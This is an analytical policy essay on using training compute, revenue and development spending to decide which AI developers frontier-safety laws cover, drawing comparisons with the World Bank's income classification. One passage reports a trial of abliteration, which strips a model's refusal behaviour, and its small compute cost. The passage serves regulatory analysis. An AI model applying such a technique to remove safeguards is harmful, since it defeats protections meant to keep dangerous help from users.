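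Developers with less compute seem to make up much of the difference in other ways. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a single year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It also reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If compute alone determined capability, a tenfold disadvantage would put a developer about 17 months behind. But Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. This comparison is rough because total spending covers much more than final training runs.

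Many efficiency gains come from experiments that richer developers pay for, and the compute used in those experiments isn't counted in a model's training total. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that developers use most of their research compute outside the final training run. A company could use a lot of compute to find a better method and then train a powerful model with relatively little. A threshold based on the final model's training compute would leave out most of what the company used.

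Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, so regulators have time to respond, and that a developer who adopts a better method isn't evading the rules. The largest developers can also use better methods, so their biggest models may stay ahead. This is a good defence if the aim is to find the most capable models at a given time, but not if the concern is a particular ability, such as guiding someone through making a weapon, because that ability is just as dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere.

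### Learning from other models

Distillation is another way to save compute. A developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. The student can acquire abilities that took the teacher far more compute to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI through its hardware, warns that distillation and the reuse of existing models could keep capable models entirely below the thresholds.

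AI developers already commonly train models on other companies' outputs. The American start-up Thinking Machines, for example, used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). How this affects a developer's tier depends partly on whether the law counts the compute used to generate such data toward the new model's total, as the EU AI Act's explanatory text does. But training the original model can take much more compute than generating the data, and an ordinary count of the new model's compute would not include that training.

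A developer can also fine-tune a model whose weights are public. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. *Thomson* (2026), a project that continued training existing models, reports about 4.6 × 10^23 operations for its larger model, less than a twentieth of the European threshold.

Some changes that matter for safety take almost no compute. Thomson's records for an earlier, smaller model include a trial of abliteration, a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. The trial ran on eight chips for 15 minutes and took about 5 × 10^18 operations, one twenty-millionth of 10^26. A rule that counted only newly added compute would miss a dangerous modification of this kind, which is a reason to count the original model's compute as well.

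### Training after pretraining and computing during use

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad collection of data. Developers then improve the model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because the later stages usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They acknowledged research that found these later improvements could help a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

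Adding the later stages to the total is therefore only a partial solution. If later training added 14%, a model pretrained with 2 × 10^25 operations would reach a total of 2.28 × 10^25, still well below the American cutoff. Yet it could perform like a model trained with 10^26 operations given a fivefold improvement, or 4 × 10^26 given a twentyfold one.

The legal texts don't follow Heim and Koessler's advice. According to the California Department of Technology, California's definition counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Counting these is the better choice now that developers use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Epoch AI declined to estimate such models' compute from their scores because the usual relationship between scores and compute may not hold for them. It thinks OpenAI's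 smaller reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

Reasoning models also do much of their computation when someone uses them, which adds nothing to their training total. A user can run a model for longer on a problem, or run it a thousand times and keep the best answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it, and that the whole approach could therefore fail.

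The paper also says that extra computation eventually stops helping unless researchers find new ways to use it, so most of a 100,000-fold increase might be wasted on a model at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. But in one set of results the paper reproduces, performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running AI models at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a job that costs $10,000 in computing would cost between about $11 and $1,100 a year later. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold.

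Extra computation during use mostly causes a training-compute threshold to miss dangerous models. This computation would be hard to include in the threshold because the amount depends on the user as well as the developer. The same model might be harmless when a student asks it one question but dangerous when a well-funded group runs it for a month. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that a lower training threshold for some systems might help, but notes that a rule based on use would be a different and more difficult kind.

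### Specialised models

General-purpose models need a great deal of compute partly because they learn about many subjects. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences can be much smaller, yet some of what it learns could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. In mid-2025, Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none in biology, audio or game playing. Every publicly known biology model was therefore below the European threshold, whether or not it was dangerous.

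Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't necessarily bring in small but risky models. The FRONTIER Act covers only foundation models, so a narrow biology model could be outside it at any level of compute. Heim and Koessler accept that some small models could pose significant risks and expect other laws to deal with part of the problem, which is reasonable if those laws exist.

### Large models that pose little danger

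A compute cutoff can also catch models that are not especially dangerous. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an early defence of compute thresholds in Transformer, stated that models like GPT-4 couldn't design bioweapons. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the European threshold. Its list of models above that threshold also includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. These can produce convincing fakes, but it is less obvious how they would help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid.

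Among the largest models, more compute doesn't reliably mean more capability. Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, its pretraining used more data than any other model's at the time, but assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. One suspected reason is that xAI lacked some of its competitors' better training methods. Measuring xAI by training compute would therefore overstate how far ahead it was.

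Overinclusion becomes more common as training compute grows, because a cutoff that once identified only the most advanced models will eventually include ordinary ones. The European Union may already have reached that point. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

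### How many models are above each threshold

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI's list identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations and another 22 that were probably below that threshold but might have been above it. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and the Claude Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is speculative. Eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. With Grok 4, which was released later, Epoch AI's estimates put at least three models above the American threshold of 10^26.

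Two forecasts from spring 2025 extend these counts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) combines trends in investment, chip performance and the number of models released each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects the number of models above each legal threshold by the end of 2028. The table gives their middle estimates, with ranges in brackets where available.

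| Date | At least 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 33 identified | 2 identified | Epoch AI |
| By 2026 | – | About 10 | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| Start of 2030 | – | Over 200 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI counts only notable models and treats all versions built on one training run as a single model. A law that counted versions separately would cover more models. There are fewer developers than models because a company can train several large ones. The 33 models on the 2025 list came from about a dozen companies.

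In Epoch AI's middle projection, the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP triples in about a year. That is far faster than the World Bank's high-income group, which has grown over decades. A regulator that planned its staffing around the first few models would soon be understaffed.

### Chinese open-weight models

The best Chinese models are close to the frontier in capability but remain below the American threshold. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Fortune described the model as comparable to Anthropic's Fable. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight release up to then, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token.

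A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, K3 would pass 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens but would need about 160 trillion to reach 10^26. That is roughly ten times the number of tokens implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. K3 is therefore probably below the American threshold, unless Moonshot used an exceptional amount of data or later training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

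Limited access to computing power has encouraged this efficiency. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company couldn't simply scale up and had to focus on fundamental research. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list included four Chinese models, from ByteDance, Zhipu AI and Huawei, and none had an estimate above 3.6 × 10^25.

Open weights make these omissions more serious because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. Epoch AI's review of its 2025 work found that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. If a new hazardous ability first appears in a closed model that the law covers, a regulator may have only a few months before a similar ability appears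 in an open model that the law does not cover.

### Hooker's critique and the first-filter defence

Hooker (2024) concluded in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the thresholds then in use were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. None of the policies explained why it had chosen 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. Researchers had also been poor at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, so there was little basis for choosing a particular threshold.

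Much of Hooker's evidence came from a public leaderboard on which small models increasingly outperformed large ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. This is weaker evidence against compute as a measure than it appears, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data takes as many operations to train as one with 80 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. Some of the smaller models that won may therefore have used more training compute than their size suggests.

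Hooker also objected that the thresholds focus on future risks. In 2024, no deployed model met the American threshold of the time, but models far below it already produced toxic text and leaked private data. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker led, warned that the approach could divert safety staff from these harms. That objection applies less to the FRONTIER Act, which explicitly targets catastrophes. Hooker recommended an index that combines several measures of risk and a threshold that adjusts automatically to each year's models.

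Heim and Koessler answered that Hooker had raised relevant problems but misunderstood what a threshold should do. In their view, compute should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve attention, and closer study should then determine which safeguards those models need. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, since a large audience is a good reason to check for harm even though it doesn't prove any.

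They conclude from this that the cruder an indicator is, the cheaper and easier to lift the duties attached to it should be. Incident reports and basic transparency reports meet that standard, but expensive safeguards meet it only if a developer can drop them when tests show they are unnecessary.

The American laws follow only half of this advice. They use compute as the first filter, but the second filter is mostly financial, so a small developer with an alarming model could still avoid the closer examination that makes a filter as crude as compute acceptable.

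If a first filter catches a harmless model, the next stage can also release it with a modest burden, but a dangerous model that the filter misses never reaches that stage. Efficiency gains, distillation, later training, extra computation during use and specialised models mainly cause the filter to miss dangerous models. California's legislature foresaw part of this problem. SB 53's findings, as reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require further legislation.

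The strongest remaining argument for compute is that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models. Transformer made this argument in its early defence of compute, noting that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. Grok 4 is an exception to this pattern, but it is still sensible to look for new abilities at developers with very large models. Compute can therefore give early warning of a dangerous ability, but it is much less useful for tracking that ability once other developers can reproduce it cheaply.

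This points towards a low cutoff with light duties. In the forecast for the end of 2028, lowering the cutoff from 10^26 to 10^25 operations roughly doubles the number of models covered, from 81 to 165. If the added duties were only a notice and incident reports, that would be a small burden in exchange for covering models trained with a tenth of the compute. A much lower cutoff would quickly become unwieldy. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations by May 2025, and even that cutoff would miss a smaller specialised model.

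## Measuring developers by revenue and development spending

California and New York use revenue to decide which frontier developers are large, while the FRONTIER Act would use both revenue and spending on AI development.

### What revenue measures

Revenue is the closest thing a company has to national income. Companies already calculate it every year, and legislators often use it to exempt small businesses from legal duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts Governor Gavin Newsom convened, cites a federal labor law that exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from some record-keeping. The report advises legislators to choose an indicator that fits their aim, and describes revenue or staff numbers as suitable for protecting start-ups.

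Revenue does not fully measure a developer's capacity because it leaves out costs and savings. Suppose one developer has revenue of $600 million, costs of $2 billion and little cash left, while another has no revenue and $3 billion in the bank. California would treat only the first as large, although the second could more easily afford the extra duties.

Revenue also gives some idea of a model's reach, since a developer with many paying customers usually has a widely used model. Reach matters even if a model could not help anyone build a weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a widely used AI system to a large bank, because an attack that made the system malfunction could disrupt businesses across the economy.

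But revenue depends on prices as well as on the number of users. Two million people who each pay $20 a month bring in $480 million a year, just below California's cutoff. Another 500 million people who use a free version without advertising add no revenue. Five thousand businesses that each pay $120,000 a year bring in $600 million, which is above the cutoff.

Revenue also arrives late. A developer might train a model in 2026, start selling it in 2027 and earn $600 million that year. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the company would not count as large until 2028, two years after the model could first have been stolen.

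### Four developers

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded the laboratory Safe Superintelligence in 2024. It planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and press reports put its fundraising at about $3 billion by April 2025. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10^26 training run cost $70 million, so such a laboratory could probably afford several runs. It could therefore have a dangerous model and plenty of money while reporting no revenue.

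Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. It would count as large under any of these laws, which is reasonable for a leading AI developer, but it would also count as large if its only frontier model were a minor experiment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that company-wide measures can cover huge firms in other industries even if those firms are just exploring AI. The World Bank may have had a similar concern when it listed rich oil exporters separately in its early years.

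DeepSeek's revenue understates its reach because it gives away its models' weights, so other companies can run the models on their own servers and keep what their customers pay. In March 2025, DeepSeek calculated that it would earn about $562,000 a day, or about $205 million a year, if it charged R1 prices for all use of its main models. It added that its actual revenue was much lower. Counting users directly would also be difficult, because developers of open models may not know who uses them.

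In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad's problems, and that it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. A revenue test would still have identified the company as large, because customers were paying for its other models. OpenAI put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of that year. If it had kept all its models to itself, the test could have missed it, as it misses Safe Superintelligence.

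A developer could also make money from a model without selling access to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that uses a powerful internal model to trade on financial markets. Its revenue might be very high even though nobody outside the company uses the model.

### How California arrived at $500 million

SB 1047, California's first major attempt to regulate frontier AI, selected models by their training cost rather than their developer's revenue. The 2024 bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

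In early July 2025, its successor, SB 53, defined a large developer by compute alone. On July 7, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed exempting smaller developers and suggested possible cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual research and development (R&D) or capital spending.

Nine days later, the bill's author agreed to add a $100 million revenue condition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited Anthropic's figure in its analysis for that day's hearing, *SB 53* (2025), and explained that the change would avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The amendment left out Anthropic's alternative based on spending, so the bill would not cover a developer with almost no revenue, however much it spent.

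The committee also quoted *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which warns against using compute alone. But the report also warns against customary company-level measures that ignore how the AI industry works, and revenue from all sources seems to be one of them. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by applying the revenue condition only to frontier developers.

The July amendments also appear to delete a finding that the 10^26 threshold covered only well-resourced developers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models. Legislators would have had less reason to add a revenue condition if they had remained confident of that finding.

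In September, the author raised the cutoff to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns, but did not explain the choice of $500 million. The same amendments gave basic duties, including incident reporting, to frontier developers below the new cutoff. The July version would have given no duties to developers below its own cutoff. The September version therefore required less of companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, but covered more companies overall.

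The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued in a joint letter that the bill should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek as a small company with an influential and potentially risky model. Their point is sound, but they overstated the gap in the bill's coverage by suggesting that it applied only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers still had the basic duties.

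Anthropic supported the September version, partly because it exempted smaller companies that were less likely to develop powerful models. This reason is weak because the revenue condition applies only to companies that have already trained, or started to train, a very large model. Anthropic's other reason, that small companies should not bear unnecessary burdens, is better.

In its comments on the draft of the California report, the Institute for Law & AI preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to company-level thresholds. SB 53 combines two measures, but the second is a company-level threshold.

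### What New York gave up

New York's original test for large developers also used a dollar threshold, though Morrison Foerster described it as based on compute. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models.

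That version counted a model as frontier if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. It also included models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's account of the amended definition mentions no rule for distilled models. New York therefore seems to have lost a useful way to cover capable models that are cheap to train.

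The change to a $500 million revenue test removes some companies from the upper tier and adds others. A laboratory that has spent $150 million on training but has no customers drops out. A retailer with $2 billion in revenue that trains one frontier model for $70 million enters, even though its model would have cost too little to count under the original law. Gluck likewise noted that the two states' original tests could cover different companies.

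Morrison Foerster expects the amendment to narrow the group of large developers and make compliance easier in both states. These are practical advantages, but neither is a reason to think that revenue indicates danger better than spending on training does.

### What development spending adds

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an example, and they also consider counting just the money spent on compute.

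Proponents expect a test based on development spending to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than AI models do. Legislators without technical training could also follow those changes more easily. Counting planned spending would let the law cover a new, well-funded laboratory before it had finished its first model, whereas a revenue test would not cover it until it had customers.

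Development spending also covers failed training runs, researchers' salaries, and the experiments that a model's training compute leaves out. It is a good sign of a company's capacity to pay for compliance, too. For a company that has just spent $1 billion on development, the hypothetical $2 million audit would cost 0.2% of that amount.

Money is an inconsistent measure of what a developer has achieved. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says monetary costs are difficult to compare between developers. A company that designs its own chips may pay less for the same computation than one that rents them, and a wasteful developer will appear more advanced than an efficient one. Spending figures also depend on what developers have to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some previously recommended practices would let developers leave substantial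 parts of their work out of the count.

Dangerous models that are cheap to develop pose a deeper problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating only the biggest spenders may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules because the most advanced models could pose risks that others do not.

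### The FRONTIER Act's two conditions

Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer must meet both financial conditions in each tier, as well as the compute test. Over 36 months, a large developer and its affiliates must have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. For a very large developer, the amounts are $5 billion and $10 billion.

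The revenue threshold for the large tier is very low, averaging less than $17 million a year, compared with more than $500 million in a single year in California. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI and has any sales will probably meet the large tier's threshold, so spending usually determines whether a company is in that tier. Revenue matters more in the very large tier, where the thresholds average about $1.7 billion a year in revenue and $3.3 billion in spending.

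The bill counts revenue from all sources. Its definition of development spending covers training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation for any kind of AI. A carmaker's work on self-driving software would therefore count if the carmaker had also trained a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers only work on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. The bill's list does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers.

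### Requiring both conditions or either one

Under an "and" test, a developer that fails either condition stays out of the higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but earned only $40 million over three years would stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. If its revenue were $4 billion, it would count as large but not very large, and would not need an outside organization to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

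An "or" test covers a developer that meets either condition. With the FRONTIER Act's dollar thresholds, it would cover many companies the bill is meant to spare. A frontier developer with $20 million in annual sales would count as "large" even if it had spent relatively little on AI. A supermarket chain that had trained one frontier model could count as "very large" because of its grocery sales. Congress would therefore have to raise the revenue thresholds if it replaced "and" with "or".

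Anthropic (2026) has since proposed a framework with a higher revenue threshold. It would cover developers of models that need more than 10^25 operations if they either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation.

Counting only revenue from AI would exclude the supermarket's grocery sales, but it would be unclear whether companies like Alphabet should count revenue from an advertisement beside an AI-written search answer. The framework refers to "AI-derived" revenue, while Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* refers to "AI-related" revenue, which could include more. Alphabet's development spending would probably determine its tier whether or not the advertising revenue counts.

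The next table applies the financial tests to the four developers. It assumes that each has passed any compute test, although DeepSeek's models are probably below 10^26 operations. The results for Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek are all uncertain because neither publishes full accounts.

| Financial test | Safe Superintelligence | Alphabet | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York now: revenue over $500 million a year | No, if it has no sales | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
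| New York's original test: over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, large: revenue and spending | No, if it has no sales | Yes | Only if it has spent $1 billion | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, very large: revenue and spending | No | Yes | Very unlikely | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act's amounts for the large tier, with "or" | Only if it has spent $1 billion | Yes | Probably, on revenue alone | Yes |
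| Spending alone: over $1 billion a year, spent or planned | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Anthropic's proposal: AI revenue over $500 million a year or R&D over $1 billion a year | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

Every test covers Alphabet and OpenAI, so the choice of test matters mainly for laboratories with little revenue and developers that give their models away. Even a test that covers developers meeting either the revenue or the spending threshold could miss such companies if the thresholds are high. If Safe Superintelligence spent the $3 billion it had reportedly raised by 2025 evenly over three years, it would spend exactly $1 billion a year and fall just short of Anthropic's cutoff. That would be three times the FRONTIER Act's threshold for the large tier.

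There is some case for requiring a minimum revenue as well as a minimum level of spending. A start-up may have spent $1 billion of its investors' money and have none left to pay an auditor. But its model could still be dangerous, and a laboratory with no revenue can be very rich.

A better rule for the large tier would use the FRONTIER Act's spending condition without its revenue condition. It would cover a secretive laboratory but not a supermarket that had trained one fairly cheap model. Congress would have to make this change, because the bill would let the Under Secretary raise the amounts but not remove either condition.

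## Calculating each developer's figure

After choosing an indicator, a designer has to write rules for calculating it. Two similar companies could land in different tiers if only one counted its parent's revenue, or the compute used in its latest round of reinforcement learning. The World Bank publishes its calculation in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it.

### The Atlas method

Countries keep their national accounts in their own currencies, so the Bank has to convert GNI into dollars before comparing them. If it used only the current exchange rate, a country whose currency fell sharply would look much poorer that year, even if its residents produced and earned as much as before. The Atlas method averages the current rate with the rates for the two previous years, after adjusting the older rates for inflation:

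Atlas rate = (E₁ × R₁ + E₂ × R₂ + E₃) ÷ 3

E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the exchange rates two years ago, last year and this year, in units of local currency per dollar. R₁ is the rise in local prices since two years ago divided by the rise in international prices over the same period, and R₂ is the same ratio since last year. The Bank measures international prices with the SDR deflator, a weighted average of prices in China, the euro area, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also uses this deflator to update the income cutoffs.

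In the World Bank's example, a currency weakens from 3 to 5 units per dollar over two years, while local prices rise by 50% and international prices by 10%.

| | Two years ago | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Local price index | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| International price index | 100 | 105 | 110 |
| Local inflation since then, relative to international | 1.36 | 1.15 | 1 |
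| Adjusted exchange rate | 4.09 | 4.58 | 5 |

The adjusted rates average 4.56, so this year's GNI of 150 billion units converts to $32.9 billion, or $2,194 for each of the country's 15 million residents. At the current exchange rate, the figure would be $2,000. The Atlas figure is higher because the currency fell by more than the difference in inflation can explain, and averaging delays part of the effect of that extra fall.

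A simple average of the three original rates is 4, which gives $2,500. That is too high because it applies exchange rates from before the recent inflation to income at today's prices. The adjustment assumes that a country's currency loses value in line with its extra inflation. Fantom and Serajuddin explain that the adjustment centres the average on the latest year rather than the middle one, where a simple average would be centred.

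If a currency falls permanently, the Atlas method only delays the effect. Suppose there is no inflation anywhere, and a country's GNI per capita is 40,000 units of its currency. Its exchange rate jumps from 4 to 8 units per dollar and stays there. The Atlas method would lower its income from $10,000 to $7,500 in the first year, $6,000 in the second and $5,000 in the third.

The Bank's method smooths exchange rates, not income. In the Bank's example, GNI was 90 billion units two years ago and 120 billion last year, but the calculation uses only this year's 150 billion. If a country's income doubled in a year while its population and Atlas rate stayed the same, its GNI per capita would double that year. A legislator who averaged three years of a developer's revenue would therefore not be following the Bank's method.

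Averaging over three years is a compromise between stability and responsiveness. The Bank averaged over seven years at some point before 1983, and Fantom and Serajuddin saw no compelling reason to change the current three-year period.

If a country's official exchange rate doesn't reflect what people pay for foreign currency, the Bank estimates another one, typically by adjusting the rate from a normal period for inflation since then. One possible warning sign is a rate that has moved more than 30% out of line with relative inflation over three years. Only a few countries need this treatment. AI spending needs a similar rule, because a developer might receive computing power from an investor in exchange for shares, or at a steep discount. A regulator could then value the computing power at the market price.

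### Why the Bank rejected purchasing power parities

A purchasing power parity (PPP) is the number of units of a currency needed to buy what one dollar buys in the United States. Haircuts, rent and other things that countries can't easily trade tend to cost less where wages are low, so market exchange rates make poorer countries look poorer than they are. Fantom and Serajuddin accept that PPPs are, in principle, the better way to compare incomes.

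The Bank objected to PPPs for practical reasons. PPPs come from the International Comparison Program, a worldwide survey of prices. When Fantom and Serajuddin wrote their 2016 paper, the program produced data only for benchmark years such as 2005 and 2011. Statisticians had to extrapolate for the years in between, and each new survey led to large revisions. A country could have changed income group because of a new price survey rather than a change in its economy.

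Fantom and Serajuddin considered two compromises. The Bank could have reclassified countries only in benchmark years, but that would have made the groups much less useful. It could also have averaged PPPs and exchange rates, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) does in one of its formulas. That average would still have depended on extrapolated prices, and any way of combining the two might have looked arbitrary.

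Using exchange rates seems to have had little effect on the accuracy of country rankings. For 2010, the rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.99. Exchange rates also give a better idea of whether a country can repay foreign debt, which matters to a lender.

The closest equivalent for AI would be to adjust training compute for efficiency, so that each operation counts for more when a developer uses better methods. In principle this would be a better guide to capability, but there is no agreed way to calculate it every year, and each revision could move developers between tiers. The Bank's experience supports counting unadjusted operations and accounting for efficiency when updating the cutoff. But unadjusted operations are probably a worse substitute than exchange rates were, because DeepSeek's large savings suggest that an efficiency adjustment would change the ranking of developers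 considerably.

### Who supplies and reviews the data

The Bank doesn't ask governments to calculate their own income group. Its Development Data Group gathers the inputs and does the calculation. As Fantom and Serajuddin described the process in 2016:

- The Bank's economist for each borrowing country usually sends in national accounts figures from local sources around March.
- The OECD and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, supply the figures for high-income economies.
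- A demographer at the Bank estimates the resident population, starting from United Nations projections.
- The IMF supplies exchange rates, and the IMF and Eurostat supply the price data for the SDR deflator.

The Bank's regional chief economists then review the estimates, and the data group's managers approve the updated cutoffs. The estimates go to the Bank's executive directors before the new fiscal year starts in July. Fantom and Serajuddin say this process separates collecting the data from using it in lending decisions.

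AI developers mostly calculate their own figures, even though a higher figure can subject them to stricter rules. Under California's SB 53, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a frontier developer's transparency report for a new model must include its release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not training compute or revenue. Outsiders can look up revenue if a company publishes audited accounts, but many private companies don't. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered.

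Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer whose model will pass 10^25 operations must send the Commission its estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how it made the estimate. The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to apply the AI Act but don't bind developers or courts.

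A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute but doesn't have to notify the Commission on that basis. The Commission may therefore never see the calculations most likely to contain an important mistake. Requiring a short notice from developers with estimates above, say, half the threshold would fix this with little extra work.

### Estimating training compute

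A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model or from the chips that trained it. The first method is the usual rule of thumb:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4% below the American threshold.

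If a developer trains a model on the same text several times, an estimate of training compute should count the tokens each time. One model in the Commission's guidelines was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. Counting the text only once would have made the estimate 164 times too low.

The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, a developer should count only the parameters active for each token. Counting all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters would make the estimate about 33 times too high.

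The second method multiplies four numbers:

Training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves. If 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 9.3 × 10^25 operations. At 45% utilisation, the total is 1.05 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. A developer near the line therefore needs to measure utilisation instead of assuming a typical value.

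The European Commission lets developers use either method, or another one, if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. It also counts every operation equally, however precise the numbers involved, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to less precise numbers, which many chips process faster.

A 30% margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training, but it leaves uncertain whether some models exceed the EU threshold. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have a true total of up to 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold, while a reported 1.4 × 10^25 could be as low as 9.8 × 10^24, just below it. The Bank's figures look much more precise, since Viet Nam missed the upper-middle group by about 0.1% of its income, but later revisions to national accounts can be far larger.

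The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total compute before the large pretraining run begins and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. SB 53 also applies from the start of training. A country's income group, by contrast, depends on income its residents have already earned.

A regulator could ask for both calculations after training. If they differ by much more than 30%, one of them probably leaves out a training stage or uses the wrong number of parameters.

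### Counting later training

If the developer of the model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations added 5% more through reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both include such training in the total, and according to Morrison Foerster, New York's law does too.

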